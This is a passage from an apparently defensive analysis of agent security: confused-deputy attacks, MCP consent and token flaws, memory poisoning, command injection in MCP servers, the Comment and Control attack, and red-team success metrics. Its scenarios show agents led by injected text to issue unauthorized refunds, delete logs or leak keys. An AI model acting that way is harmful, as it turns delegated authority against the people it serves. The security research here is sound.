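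That rule is too strict for some jobs. The shop may want the agent to tell employees the average pay in their team, although they can't read the records behind it. A deputy often exists to do what its users can't do themselves, as Hardy's compiler did when it saved its statistics. The shop then has to authorize the answer instead of access to the records, and employees can combine several permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. If the six people in a team earn £31,000 on average, and the five other than Priya earn £30,000 on average, then Priya earns 6 × 31,000 − 5 × 30,000, or £36,000. Surapani and colleagues compare agents with statistical databases, which have long had this problem, but say the usual remedies, such as adding random noise to the answers, don't carry over directly to an agent that combines several tools.

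A user can also use an agent to change things they don't have permission to change themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to delete them.

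Sharing one credential among several agents makes this worse. If the shop's payroll, support and scheduling agents all use the same key, the database can't set different limits for each, and anyone who steals the key from the least protected agent gets the access of all three. The log also shows the same name for every call. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable human behind it more dangerous than a call with no credential, because the first looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems, but they don't claim that the sample was representative.

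### Two uses of "confused deputy"

Siu and colleagues reserve "confused deputy" for cases like the salary request, in which an authenticated user gets an agent to reach something the user can't. Surapani and colleagues also apply it to indirect prompt injection, since there too an agent uses legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance contains both uses. It describes a low-privileged user manipulating a high-privileged agent, and in its longest example an attacker compromises a tool and then uses a procurement agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments.

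The two kinds of case need different checks:

| | Salary request | Refund prompted by a hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the agent its task | The warehouse worker | A staff member |
| Who benefits | The warehouse worker | The customer |
| Does checking the requester's permissions stop it? | Yes | No, because the staff member may pay refunds |
| Does tracing the instruction to its source stop it? | No, because the worker really did ask | Yes, if customers may not direct refunds |

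The narrow use makes it clear that somebody forgot to check the requester's permissions. It also distinguishes the salary request from injection, which matters because even a perfect injection detector would not flag the worker's question.

The wider use of "confused deputy" draws attention to the agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of an injection depends on what the agent can do when it reads the hostile text, not on how sophisticated the text is. A crude command that succeeds against an agent with an administrator's credential can do more harm than a clever one that succeeds against an agent with access to a single calendar. The wider use also fits Hardy's account, which blamed the compiler's two sources of authority. But a reader who sees the term in an incident report can't tell which check was missing.

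Whether the narrow use covers an attack can depend on how the attacker's words reach the agent. A customer who logs in and chats with the support agent directly is an authenticated user, so if they persuade it to show another customer's order, the narrow use covers the attack. If they write the same words in a ticket that a staff member's agent reads later, only the wider use does.

### Authority along a chain of agents

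A larger system may have a main agent, the orchestrator, that divides a task among sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues describe such systems with a principal hierarchy of five layers: the human user, the operator that set the system up, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools or services. Authority should narrow as it passes along this chain, a property they call attenuation.

Suppose a bookkeeper at the shop asks the main agent to summarize the March invoices in a shared mailbox. This adapts an example by Surapani and colleagues. The authority at each layer should be roughly as follows:

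| Layer | Principal | Authority for this task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bookkeeper | May read and pay invoices, but delegates only reading the March ones |
| 1 | Shop, as operator | Lets agents read the mailbox and pay approved suppliers |
| 2 | Main agent | May read the March invoices until the summary is finished |
| 3 | Finance sub-agent | May read the three invoices it receives and return the totals |
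| 4 | Mailbox and payment service | The mailbox returns the invoices; the payment service accepts no call for this task |

If *A₀* is what the bookkeeper delegated, *A₁* is what the shop allows, and *A₂* and *A₃* are what the two agents can do, then the chain is sound when

*A₂* ⊆ *A₀* ∩ *A₁* and *A₃* ⊆ *A₂*

The intersection is necessary because a user can ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator can offer a tool that a particular user is not allowed to use.

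Now suppose one invoice contains a demand for immediate payment. The main agent hands this invoice to the finance sub-agent with a short description of the task, but doesn't mention that the task is read-only. The sub-agent has its own credential for making payments, because it also pays bills. It proposes the payment, and the payment service accepts the credential. The call is valid and comes from a known agent, and nothing in it shows that the bookkeeper asked only for a summary. The sub-agent can now do more than the main agent could, so *A₃* is no longer a subset of *A₂*.

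Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of text came from. The mailbox belongs in both because an agent needs permission to read it and takes in text from it. In the invoice example, the payment service had neither record. The first would have shown that nobody had delegated a payment, and the second that the demand came from a supplier's message.

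An agent's authority can also become too broad over time. A credential may remain valid after the summary is finished, or the shop may approve an agent to read a calendar and later connect it to email without a new review. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a support system that checks a scheduling component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later compromises the component uses the old approval to reach customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

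These scenarios are invented, and the hierarchy describes a system but hasn't been tested as a defence. Real delegation chains are also more complicated. Surapani and colleagues note that they can branch and merge, so one sub-agent may be working for two users with different rights. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't specify how authority should pass from one agent to another. Surapani and colleagues review several proposals for credentials whose permissions narrow at each step, but describe the agreement among them as a design intuition shared by a few early sources.

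### Consent and tokens in MCP

MCP makes authorization optional. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, adds that the protocol gives clients and servers no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. If one employee may read records and another may also delete them, MCP itself doesn't pass that difference to the server.

Servers that do use authorization generally use OAuth. The program usually starts by sending the user to a consent screen. If the user agrees, the program receives a short-lived code at an address it registered earlier. It then exchanges the code for a token, which it sends with each call.

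The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused-deputy problem in proxy servers, which connect agents to an outside service. For example, the shop's agents might reach a bookkeeping service through one.

1. The proxy has a single fixed identity at the service and uses it on behalf of every program.
2. The bookkeeper approves access for the shop's agent. The service leaves a cookie in the bookkeeper's browser that records consent to the proxy's identity.
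3. An attacker registers a program with the proxy, which accepts new programs automatically, and gets the bookkeeper to open a link that requests access for it.
4. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The code goes to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the service as the bookkeeper.

The bookkeeper consented to a different program, and the cookie identifies only the proxy. The guidance requires the proxy to keep its own list of the programs each user has approved. The proxy must also show a consent screen before it contacts the service, with the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. No language model makes a decision in any of the five steps, so even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent this attack.

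The attack requires all four conditions: the fixed identity, automatic registration, the cookie and the missing consent check. WorkOS (2026), a login software vendor, notes that the July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates automatic registration, formally called dynamic client registration. But the MCP authorization specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still lists it as one of three ways to register, so existing proxies may continue to offer it.

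The other problem, token passthrough, starts when a server accepts a token meant for a different service. Each token should have an audience, the service meant to accept it. Suppose an employee holds a token for the shop's stock system, and a refund server accepts it without checking the audience. The employee can now use the refund server without having been given access to it. If the refund server also forwards the token unchanged to the payment service, that service may treat the call as the refund server's own, or as one the refund server has already checked. The logs may then record the wrong caller, and a thief with a stolen token could use the refund server to reach other systems. The guidance prohibits servers from accepting any token that wasn't issued for them.

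That rule restricts where a token works without limiting what its holder may do there. In the salary example, the worker would still get the list even if the agent's token had the right audience. The NSA describes a similar problem in GitHub's MCP server, where one approval could cover all of a user's repositories even if the task concerned only one.

MCP's guidance also warns about handles, the identifiers that servers issue for data they keep between calls. The current version of the protocol has no sessions, so a server that stores a shopping cart, for example, gives the agent a handle, and the agent sends it back as an ordinary tool argument in later calls. If the server accepts the handle from anyone, one customer can open another's cart by guessing or stealing its handle. Hostile text could also supply the handle, since the model fills in this argument like any other. The guidance says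 servers should link each handle to the user named in a verified token and reject it from anyone else. The NSA's May 2026 warnings about hijacked sessions refer to an earlier version of MCP, but a server that doesn't check who is using a handle has the same weakness.

### False permissions in memory

An attacker can also plant a false statement about permissions in an agent's memory, an attack called memory poisoning. In an example by Siu and colleagues, an agent reads in a malicious document that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases, and it saves this claim in its memory. When Alice asks in a later session for data she has no right to see, the agent retrieves the claim and treats her as an administrator.

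The attack succeeds only if the saved note affects the decision to give Alice the data. If the database looks up Alice's rights in its own records, the note can change what the model proposes but not what the database returns. If the database checks only the agent's credential, as in the salary example, only the model's judgment can prevent Alice from getting the data, and the note has corrupted that judgment.

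The claim was easier to distrust when it arrived, because the harness had just fetched it from an outside document. If the harness saves the claim without recording its source, a later session receives it as memory, alongside the user's preferences and the operator's instructions. Surapani and colleagues cite a study by Patlan and colleagues that found agents can be more vulnerable to injections in memory than to direct ones, because a false entry looks like established context. The attacker also doesn't have to be present, or have any access, when the agent acts on the claim.

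Even without an attacker, an agent can remember a real permission from one task and wrongly use it in another. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that sees an administrator's credential while debugging a development system and four days later uses it for an unrelated check on the live system. Most tests would miss this because they clear the agent's memory between tasks.

### Text passed to another agent

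The record of where text came from can be lost within a single task when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the support agent reads a customer's message about a new bank account and writes an instruction for a separate payments agent: "Refund £48 for order 5521 to the account ending 3306." The instruction accurately states what the customer wants, but the payments agent receives it from another of the shop's agents, and it doesn't show that only the customer vouched for the account.

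The NSA uses the term "unverified task propagation" for tasks that pass between servers or agents without a check on their origin, scope or intent. It warns that one agent's output can become the next agent's instructions. Surapani and colleagues cite a demonstration by Lee and colleagues in which an injected instruction copied itself from agent to agent like a computer worm. Authenticating the agents to each other doesn't prevent this, because each message does come from the agent it claims to come from. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that coding harnesses can present content from a tool as a user's instruction when they reconstruct a model's context.

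To preserve provenance, the harness has to store the source with the text. A cautious rule is to treat a summary as coming from the least trusted source that contributed to it. But nearly every summary in a support queue includes something a customer wrote, so under this rule the payments agent would have to treat nearly every task as a customer's request. The shop could avoid this by passing the order, amount and account as separate fields, each with its own source. The payments agent could then check each argument separately, as described earlier, and replace only the account number.

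## How these attacks differ from attacks on a tool's code

In the refund attacks described so far, issue_refund worked correctly, but the agent should not have called it. A tool can also fail to meet its specification because of a flaw in its code. Distinguishing the two problems shows who has to fix what. They can be hard to distinguish because an attacker can use hostile text to reach a flaw through the agent that an outsider couldn't reach directly.

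### Four questions

1. Did the tool do what its specification says?
2. Would the same call be harmful if an authorized person made it on purpose?
3. Would replacing the model with a careful human remove the problem?
4. Does the repair belong in the tool, the harness or the policy (the shop's rules about who may do what)?

Suppose that issue_refund also prints a receipt, and that its programmer made a mistake in this step. An ordinary account number causes no trouble, but a specially written value makes the server run a command that the sender chose. The refund case then has four versions:

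| Version | Did the tool follow its specification? | Harmful if authorized and deliberate? | Would a careful human remove the problem? | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket leads the agent to refund £48 to an account that only the ticket mentions | Yes | No, because the shop can redirect a refund | Mostly, by checking the payment record | Harness, following the shop's policy on redirected refunds |
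| Someone sends the specially written value straight to issue_refund | No | Yes | No, because no model is involved | Tool |
| A ticket leads the agent to send that value | No | Yes | It would close this route but leave the flaw | Tool first, then harness |
| The refund is correct, but the confirmation includes the customer's display name, which contains an instruction | Yes | No | Mostly, by ignoring the name | Tool's specification, or a harness that removes the field |

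The second question is usually the best way to tell the cases apart. An employee who can redirect refunds might have a good reason to pay £48 to a new account, so that call is harmful only because a customer caused it, whereas no employee has a good reason to run hidden commands through a refund tool.

The third question is whether better judgment would help. People can lack good judgment too, and real employees fall for messages about a new bank account. In the direct attack on the flaw, the attacker reaches the tool without having to fool anyone, so neither a more careful person nor a better model would help.

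Answering the first question requires a specification, and many tools have only a minimal one. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular MCP servers. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and only 7% included any security restriction. A supplier may have fuller documents elsewhere, but someone who has only the description often can't determine what the tool's restrictions are.

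Missing access checks are particularly hard to classify. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public shop chatbot that gave customers' email addresses and delivery details to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a pattern, so an outsider could work through them. The lookup function returned the record for each number, which may be what its specification required. That behavior would be acceptable in a tool for staff, but it became a security problem when the shop connected the function to a public chatbot. A careful human in the chatbot's place would have asked for proof of identity, but the function would still have returned the records to any other program that called it. The fix is to make the function check who owns the order.

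### Command injection and path traversal

The mistake in the receipt step is a command injection flaw. A shell is a program that runs text as commands, and a semicolon ends one command and starts another. Suppose issue_refund makes a receipt by joining "make-receipt" to the account value and sending the result to the shell. If the value is 3306, the shell runs one command, but if it contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the shell runs both with all the server's permissions.

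This is the same mistake as in SQL injection, and the best repair is similar. The program can pass the command's name and each argument to the operating system separately, without a shell. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) rates this as the strongest repair seen in its study of MCP servers, because a value can no longer turn into a command. However, the program that runs may still treat a value as one of its own options. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes this problem in Anthropic's MCP server for git, a system that records versions of code. The server passed arguments to git without checking them, so an attacker could supply an option where the server expected ordinary data.

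Path traversal is a flaw in how a tool finds files. Suppose the shop has a tool that shows the photo attached to a ticket. The tool joins the name of the ticket's folder to the photo's file name, which the customer chose. In a file path, two dots mean the folder above. If the file name in ticket 318 begins with two dots and then names ticket 319's folder, the tool opens another customer's photo. An attacker who goes up enough folders might reach any file the server can read.

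To fix this, the tool has to work out the full path before checking that it is inside the right folder. The git server had this flaw too. Its operator could restrict it to one repository, but the server didn't fully check the path, so a caller could reach others. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17.

Security researchers call flaws of this kind taint-style because a value from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. Another example is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a tool fetches any web address it receives, including addresses inside a company's network that an outsider couldn't open. None of these flaws requires a language model, and programmers knew about them long before MCP.

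### CVE-2025-5277, a case with both problems

The community project aws-mcp-server lets an assistant run commands for Amazon's cloud services. In April 2025 the security company Snyk reported a command injection flaw in it, now listed as CVE-2025-5277. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the attacker never contacts the server:

1. A developer downloads a code repository that the attacker controls. A comment in one file contains an encoded instruction.
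2. The developer refers to that file in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, which puts the file's text into the model's context.
3. The model decodes the instruction, which tells it to add some text to every later command for the server.
4. The developer asks for a list of their cloud storage. The model proposes the right command with the extra text at the end, and Cursor asks the developer to approve it.
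5. The server checks that the command starts with the name of Amazon's program, and then runs the extra text as a second command.

Injected text influenced the call, but the command injection happened in the server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use this case to argue that the model in such attacks usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts what the model sends, rather than creating the flaw itself. Snyk's test supports this, because its researchers first triggered the flaw with a debugging program and no model.

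The demonstration had limits. It worked only when the developer referred to the hostile file directly. Downloading the repository or making a vague request wasn't enough. The second command was also harmless. Snyk thinks most people would approve the call without much thought, but it didn't test that on developers.

If the maintainer repaired only the server, the agent would still follow instructions hidden in files. It could no longer run other programs through this tool, but it could use the developer's access to the cloud account to send permitted commands that the developer never requested. To prevent this, the harness would have to compare each command with the developer's request. The shop would have the same problem if it repaired the receipt step but left the agent free to refund £48 to any account.

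If someone fixed only the prompt injection, perhaps with a model that never obeyed text in files, the server would still run whatever came after a semicolon. A user or another program could trigger the flaw. According to the security company ZeroPath, aws-mcp-server can also accept connections over a network, which would let an outsider reach such a flaw without an agent.

Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025. The first repair, two days later, was incomplete, and the maintainer finished it after Snyk pointed out the remaining code. The US National Vulnerability Database published its record, *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* (2025), in May. The record gives Snyk's severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and the agency that runs the database hasn't provided its own.

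Snyk also tested a server that converts documents to a simple text format. One of its tools would open any file the server could read. In the demonstration, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to open a system file with this tool and send the contents out with another. Repairing the server would have helped more here, because if the tool had opened only files from an approved folder, the agent could have followed the instruction and still not obtained that system file.

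### A search of 39,884 servers

It is hard to tell from a tool's code alone whether an agent would ever send the input that triggers a flaw. Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to test this and ran it on 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers.

VIPER-MCP first traces each tool's arguments through the code to see whether one can reach a sensitive operation without an adequate check, and then works out which tool an agent would have to call. It covers command injection, path traversal and SSRF. In the second stage, a language model writes requests intended to make an agent call that tool with a hostile value. VIPER-MCP runs the server, gives the requests to an agent and records what reaches the sensitive operation. It rewords the request if the agent picks the wrong tool, and changes the value if the agent picks the right tool but the value has no effect.

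The search found 106 previously unknown flaws. Sun and colleagues observed the harmful effect of each one and reported them all to the developers, and 67 had CVE numbers by the time of the paper. The search found about one flaw for every 376 repositories, but this rate doesn't measure how common flaws are, because VIPER-MCP covers only three types and some servers need outside services that weren't available during the search.

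Models often changed the hostile values by removing semicolons, correcting odd-looking addresses or rewriting quotation marks, apparently because the values looked like mistakes. In one case VIPER-MCP took eight rounds to get a hostile value through unchanged and show its effect. These changes give a server some accidental protection, but little against a persistent attacker. A test on 130 servers with known flaws compared five models as the agent. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw in 83 to 88 of the servers, whichever model acted as the agent.

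In its strongest set-up, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of those 130 servers, a miss rate of 7.7%. It raised no false alarms on another 130 servers that two experts had judged safe. Two existing scanners missed 64% and 73% of the flawed servers. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the flawed servers itself. The paper attributes the ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers, where its miss rate was therefore about 16%. That is still much lower than the scanners' overall rates.

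These attacks were direct requests to the agent, so they show that an agent can trigger the flaws, but not how often text in a ticket or on a web page would make it do so.

VIPER-MCP doesn't count a tool as flawed if its purpose is to run any command. This follows from the first question, since such a tool does what its specification says. A tool that should run only certain commands is flawed if it runs others, as aws-mcp-server did. The rule therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the list of CVEs, which includes a server called command-executor-mcp-server.

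### Two collections of reported flaws

He and colleagues built a dataset of MCP flaws from public CVE records. They searched records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119, of which 108 remained after they removed duplicates and invalid entries. Most of these concerned something else with the same initials, such as parts of the Linux operating system. Another 12 mentioned MCP only in passing or lacked details, which left 24.

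Shi and colleagues searched the NVD in February 2026 and kept 35 records about open-source MCP servers. They added 18 reports from the public issue lists of popular servers, for a total of 53 flaws in 45 servers. The three studies found these types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Sun and colleagues (67 with CVE numbers) | He and colleagues (24) | Shi and colleagues (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 34 | 7 | 27 |
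| Path traversal | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| SSRF | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Other ways to run code | Not covered | 4 | 2 |
| Unauthorized access | Not covered | 2 | 6 |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a server on the user's own computer) | Not covered | 2 | 4 |
| Other | Not covered | 4 | 2 |

The first column counts a server with two types of flaw twice, once under each type. Command injection is the most common type in all three columns, and path traversal comes second. These figures depend partly on what researchers look for. Command injection is serious and fairly easy to demonstrate, so people may report it more often than a subtle mistake in permissions.

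The dataset of 24 records is probably too small and incomplete to support many further conclusions. He and colleagues state that they kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories, but their list omits CVE-2025-5277, which had been public for nine months with a severity score of 9.4. They rate 21 of the 24 flaws as high or critical, but this may only be because serious flaws are more likely to get a CVE record.

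He and colleagues also conclude that flaws in servers tend to come from unchecked input, while those in client programs and shared libraries tend to involve access, stored passwords and similar problems. Their own list doesn't support the claim about clients and libraries, where eight of the 13 flaws are command injection or another way to run code. One was in Orval, a program that generates code from a description of an online service. Before the flaw was fixed, text in one field of that description could become part of the generated program. This closely resembles a poisoned tool description, but the attack works without any model reading the text.

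Repairs took more work than the textbook examples suggest. Among the flaws Shi and colleagues studied, the average repair changed about 204 lines of code in three or four files and took 37 days from the first public report. Four of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable.

### Warnings as a substitute for repairs

Because repairs are slow and often incomplete, Shi and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful calls without changing the server. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's definition to flag arguments that might be dangerous. It then adds a warning to the tool's description, listing the sensitive operation, the risky arguments, the likely flaws and the calls the model should refuse. It also adds a reflection step, in which the model reviews each call before the harness runs it.

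The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious requests based on the flaws they had collected. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in repeated trials:

| Warning in the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning about such flaws | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
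| SpellSmith's warning | 9.1% | 0.1% |

With both parts, only one of the 792 requests succeeded. Most of this effect came from reflection, which alone cut the success rate to 3.2%. A warning about the wrong flaw worked much better than a general one and almost as well as SpellSmith's, so the details of the warning seem to matter less than Shi and colleagues suggest. The model may simply have become more suspicious. If so, it may also refuse more honest requests, but the experiment measured only attacks.

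The requests were also fixed, whereas VIPER-MCP rewrites a request after each failure. An attacker who did the same against SpellSmith might succeed more often. Newer models might also respond differently from GPT-4o.

Even if the model heeded every warning, the flaw would remain in the server, and anyone who could call the tool without the model could still exploit it. Shi and colleagues intend SpellSmith partly for servers whose code is unavailable or hard to change, where it could be a useful temporary measure. SpellSmith assumes an honest supplier, so it doesn't address deliberately malicious tools.

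### Who has to fix an injection path

A code flaw such as CVE-2025-5277 has an obvious place for the repair, even if the maintainer gets it wrong the first time, but injection through a correct tool does not. Some injection attacks, including EchoLeak, have CVE numbers, while vendors have treated others as a limit of the design or as the responsibility of whoever connects the parts.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on three coding agents that he called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. All three can run in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a code repository. An outsider writes an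 instruction in, for example, a comment or the title of a proposed change. The harness puts that text into the model's context in a job that has access to secret keys, and the agent can end up publishing a key.

securityv0's *The Incident* (2026) states that none of the three cases received a CVE number and that the vendors handled them as product bugs. First-hand evidence supports only part of the story. In Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster reposted, he gives the number of the report to Google and a bounty of $1,337. So Google did pay for an injection attack on a coding agent, but the claim about CVE numbers comes from a secondhand account and still needs confirmation from the vendors or the researchers.

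Even if the claim is correct, the lack of a CVE number wouldn't mean that the vendors denied the problem. Google paid for the report, and 39 of the flaws that VIPER-MCP found also had no CVE number when the paper appeared. CVE numbers are still useful because security software uses CVE records to warn people who run an old version, which matters most for components that developers install in their own projects. EchoLeak got a number even though customers had nothing to install.

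By the four questions, Comment and Control is an injection through tools that worked correctly. GitHub returned titles and comments as people had written them. A careful human who read such a title wouldn't have published a secret key. The repair therefore belongs mainly in the harness, which gave an agent both a stranger's text and the keys. GitHub was already filtering the settings available to the agent, scanning for secrets and restricting network connections, all outside the model. Guan writes that he got past all three protections, so a repair outside the model can fail too.

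One can reasonably argue against treating every such path as a vulnerability. Any agent that reads outside text might follow instructions in it, and no vendor has a patch that removes this possibility. If each path got a CVE number, the catalogue would fill with entries that nobody could close. The makers of general-purpose components also don't know what their users will connect to them. LangChain and Microsoft took roughly this position when they rejected the reports about hostile tool descriptions.

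But this argument is much weaker for a finished product. A company that sells a coding agent decides which text the agent reads, which keys it holds and what it can publish. The company can change any of these without solving prompt injection in general. Responsibility should mostly fall on whoever gave the agent its authority and exposed it to hostile text. In the shop example, that is the shop, unless it bought the support agent as a complete product.

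Zhang and colleagues found tools that could deliver hostile text to a model, and the same reasoning applies to them. The read_ticket tool has to return the customer's complaint, so it isn't flawed. But if issue_refund returns a display name that no one uses, its designer could easily remove the field, so it seems fair to call the field a defect even though the tool follows its specification.

People also disagree about ordinary flaws in code. In September 2025, Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported another command injection flaw in aws-mcp-server, the same project as in CVE-2025-5277. The maintainer rejected the report in December. Zero Day Initiative published it the following April as *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), advising users to restrict their use of the product. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059*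 (2026) lists a flaw with the same description, so the rejection didn't prevent the flaw from getting a CVE number.

ZeroPath interprets the rejection as a disagreement about the project's security boundary. That disagreement could arise from the second of the four questions. A developer who runs the server on their own computer can already run any command there, so a direct call gives them nothing new. This argument fails if the server accepts connections from a network or if a stranger's text can influence the call, because someone else can then use the developer's authority.

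### How the standard categories divide the cases

Three widely used systems classify these attacks by different things. OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, publishes a list of the main risks in applications that use language models. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. CWE, also from MITRE, is a catalogue of types of weakness in software, and CVE records usually refer to it. The four versions of the refund case would fit into them roughly as follows:

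| Version | OWASP's list for language models | MITRE ATLAS | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool, unauthorized call | Prompt injection; excessive agency | Indirect prompt injection | Missing authorization (CWE-862), if the harness should have checked the call |
| Flawed tool, direct call | No specific entry | No specific technique | Command injection (CWE-78) |
| Injection that triggers the flaw | Prompt injection; improper output handling | Indirect prompt injection | Command injection (CWE-78) |
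| Correct tool, needless outside text | Prompt injection, if the text changes what the model does | Indirect prompt injection, if an attacker planted the text | Possibly CWE-1427, which covers untrusted input in a model's prompt |

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list. OWASP's definition, as quoted by Snyk, covers prompts that change a model's behaviour "in unintended ways", whether or not a tool has a flaw. "Excessive agency" covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than they need, and "improper output handling" covers software that trusts a model's output without checking it. These categories are useful to someone designing an agent, but they don't identify the line of code to repair.

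By contrast, CWE-78 identifies the kind of mistake a programmer should look for, but it applies equally whether someone calls the flawed code directly or an attacker reaches it through an agent. The NVD record for CVE-2025-5277 mentions a crafted prompt in its description but lists CWE-78 as the only category, so anyone counting prompt injection cases by CWE number would miss it. For the same reason, a table of flaw types such as the one above can't show how many of the flaws an outsider could reach by writing text for an agent to read.

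## How red teams measure success

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached a goal the testers chose. That rate depends on the agent, but also on how the testers set up the trials and what they counted.

### What a test has to fix

Suppose the shop hires a red team to test its support agent. Before the first trial, the team has to make five choices:

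| Choice | A reasonable answer | A change that would alter the rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task | "Refund the customer who wrote ticket 318" | "Summarize ticket 318", which makes any refund look out of place |
| The text the attacker may write | The message field | The whole output of read_ticket, including the staff note |
| The attacker's goal | A £48 refund to an account named only in the message | Any refund at all |
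| The number of tries | One ticket | Twenty tickets, with a chance to read the agent's reply to each |
| The evidence of success | The payment service records the transfer | The model proposes the call |

Two tests can use the phrase "attack success rate" for different events, which makes it easy to overlook the evidence behind each rate. Many tests have a language model read the record of a trial and judge whether the attack worked. This is cheap and can handle any goal, but the model makes mistakes. Checking direct evidence, such as payment records, is more reliable but works only for goals that leave a trace.

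The testers also have to show that the attack caused the harm. In LivePI, a test of injection against a working agent, Zhao and colleagues define success as

Success = *A* × *M*

where *M* is 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved and *A* is 1 if the attacker's text affected what the agent did. Without *A*, a refund that the agent would have issued anyway would count as an attack. Control trials are another way to check this. If the agent sends refunds to the wrong account in 2% of trials with harmless tickets and 5% with hostile ones, only about three of those five percentage points come from the attack.

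Some tests also require concealment. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), participants had to make an agent act against its user without the user noticing. If the shop's agent paid the thief and then told the staff member which account it had used, the attack would fail by that standard, even though the shop would have lost £48 unless somebody reversed the payment.

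### Reading, calling and executing

A test of a tool-using agent can record three separate events:

- *R*: the agent reads the attacker's text in a usable form.
- *C*: the model emits the unauthorized call.
- *X*: the call executes.

If an executed call always does harm, the earlier formula shortens to

P(harm) = P(*R*) × P(*C* | *R*) × P(*X* | *R*, *C*)

Suppose customers send 1,000 hostile tickets. The agent reads 500 of them, the model proposes a bad refund after 100 of those, and the permission check lets 40 of the refund calls run. The chance of harm per hostile ticket is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%.

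Three red teams could test this agent and honestly report three different success rates. A team that puts the text straight into the context and counts proposed calls would report 20%. A team that does the same but counts executed calls would report 8%, because 40 of the 500 tickets the agent read led to a payment. A team that sends real tickets and checks the bank account would report 4%. MCPTox, which tests poisoned tool descriptions, uses the first method.

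Combining factors from different tests is risky because a change in one can affect another. Suppose the shop switches to a model that proposes the bad refund after only 25 of the 500 tickets. The new model rejects the clumsy attacks, so the calls it still proposes look more like ordinary refunds, and the permission check lets 20 of the 25 through. The number of bad calls has fallen by three quarters, but bad payments have only halved, from 40 to 20. Multiplying the new model's rate by the old rate for the check would have predicted 10.

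### One try and a hundred tries

The earlier calculation for a customer who sends 100 hostile tickets has a general form. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% per try, 100 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attacks violate this assumption in two ways, one of which makes the result too high and the other too low.

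First, some situations are harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent always fails in one situation out of 100 and never fails in the rest. Its average failure rate is 1% per try, but an attacker who repeats the same attack in one randomly chosen situation still has only a 1% chance of success after 100 tries. If the tries were independent, the chance would be 63%. Most agents will fall between these two cases, so 63% is an upper limit for an attacker who repeats an attack without learning anything.

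Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker gets more tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The increase was smaller than independent tries at 4.7% would have produced, which is about 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100.

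Second, an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which makes the next try more likely to succeed. Suppose the first ten tries each have a 1% chance of success, the next ten 5%, and the last ten 20%. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 94%. With thirty independent tries at 1% each, it would be about 26%.

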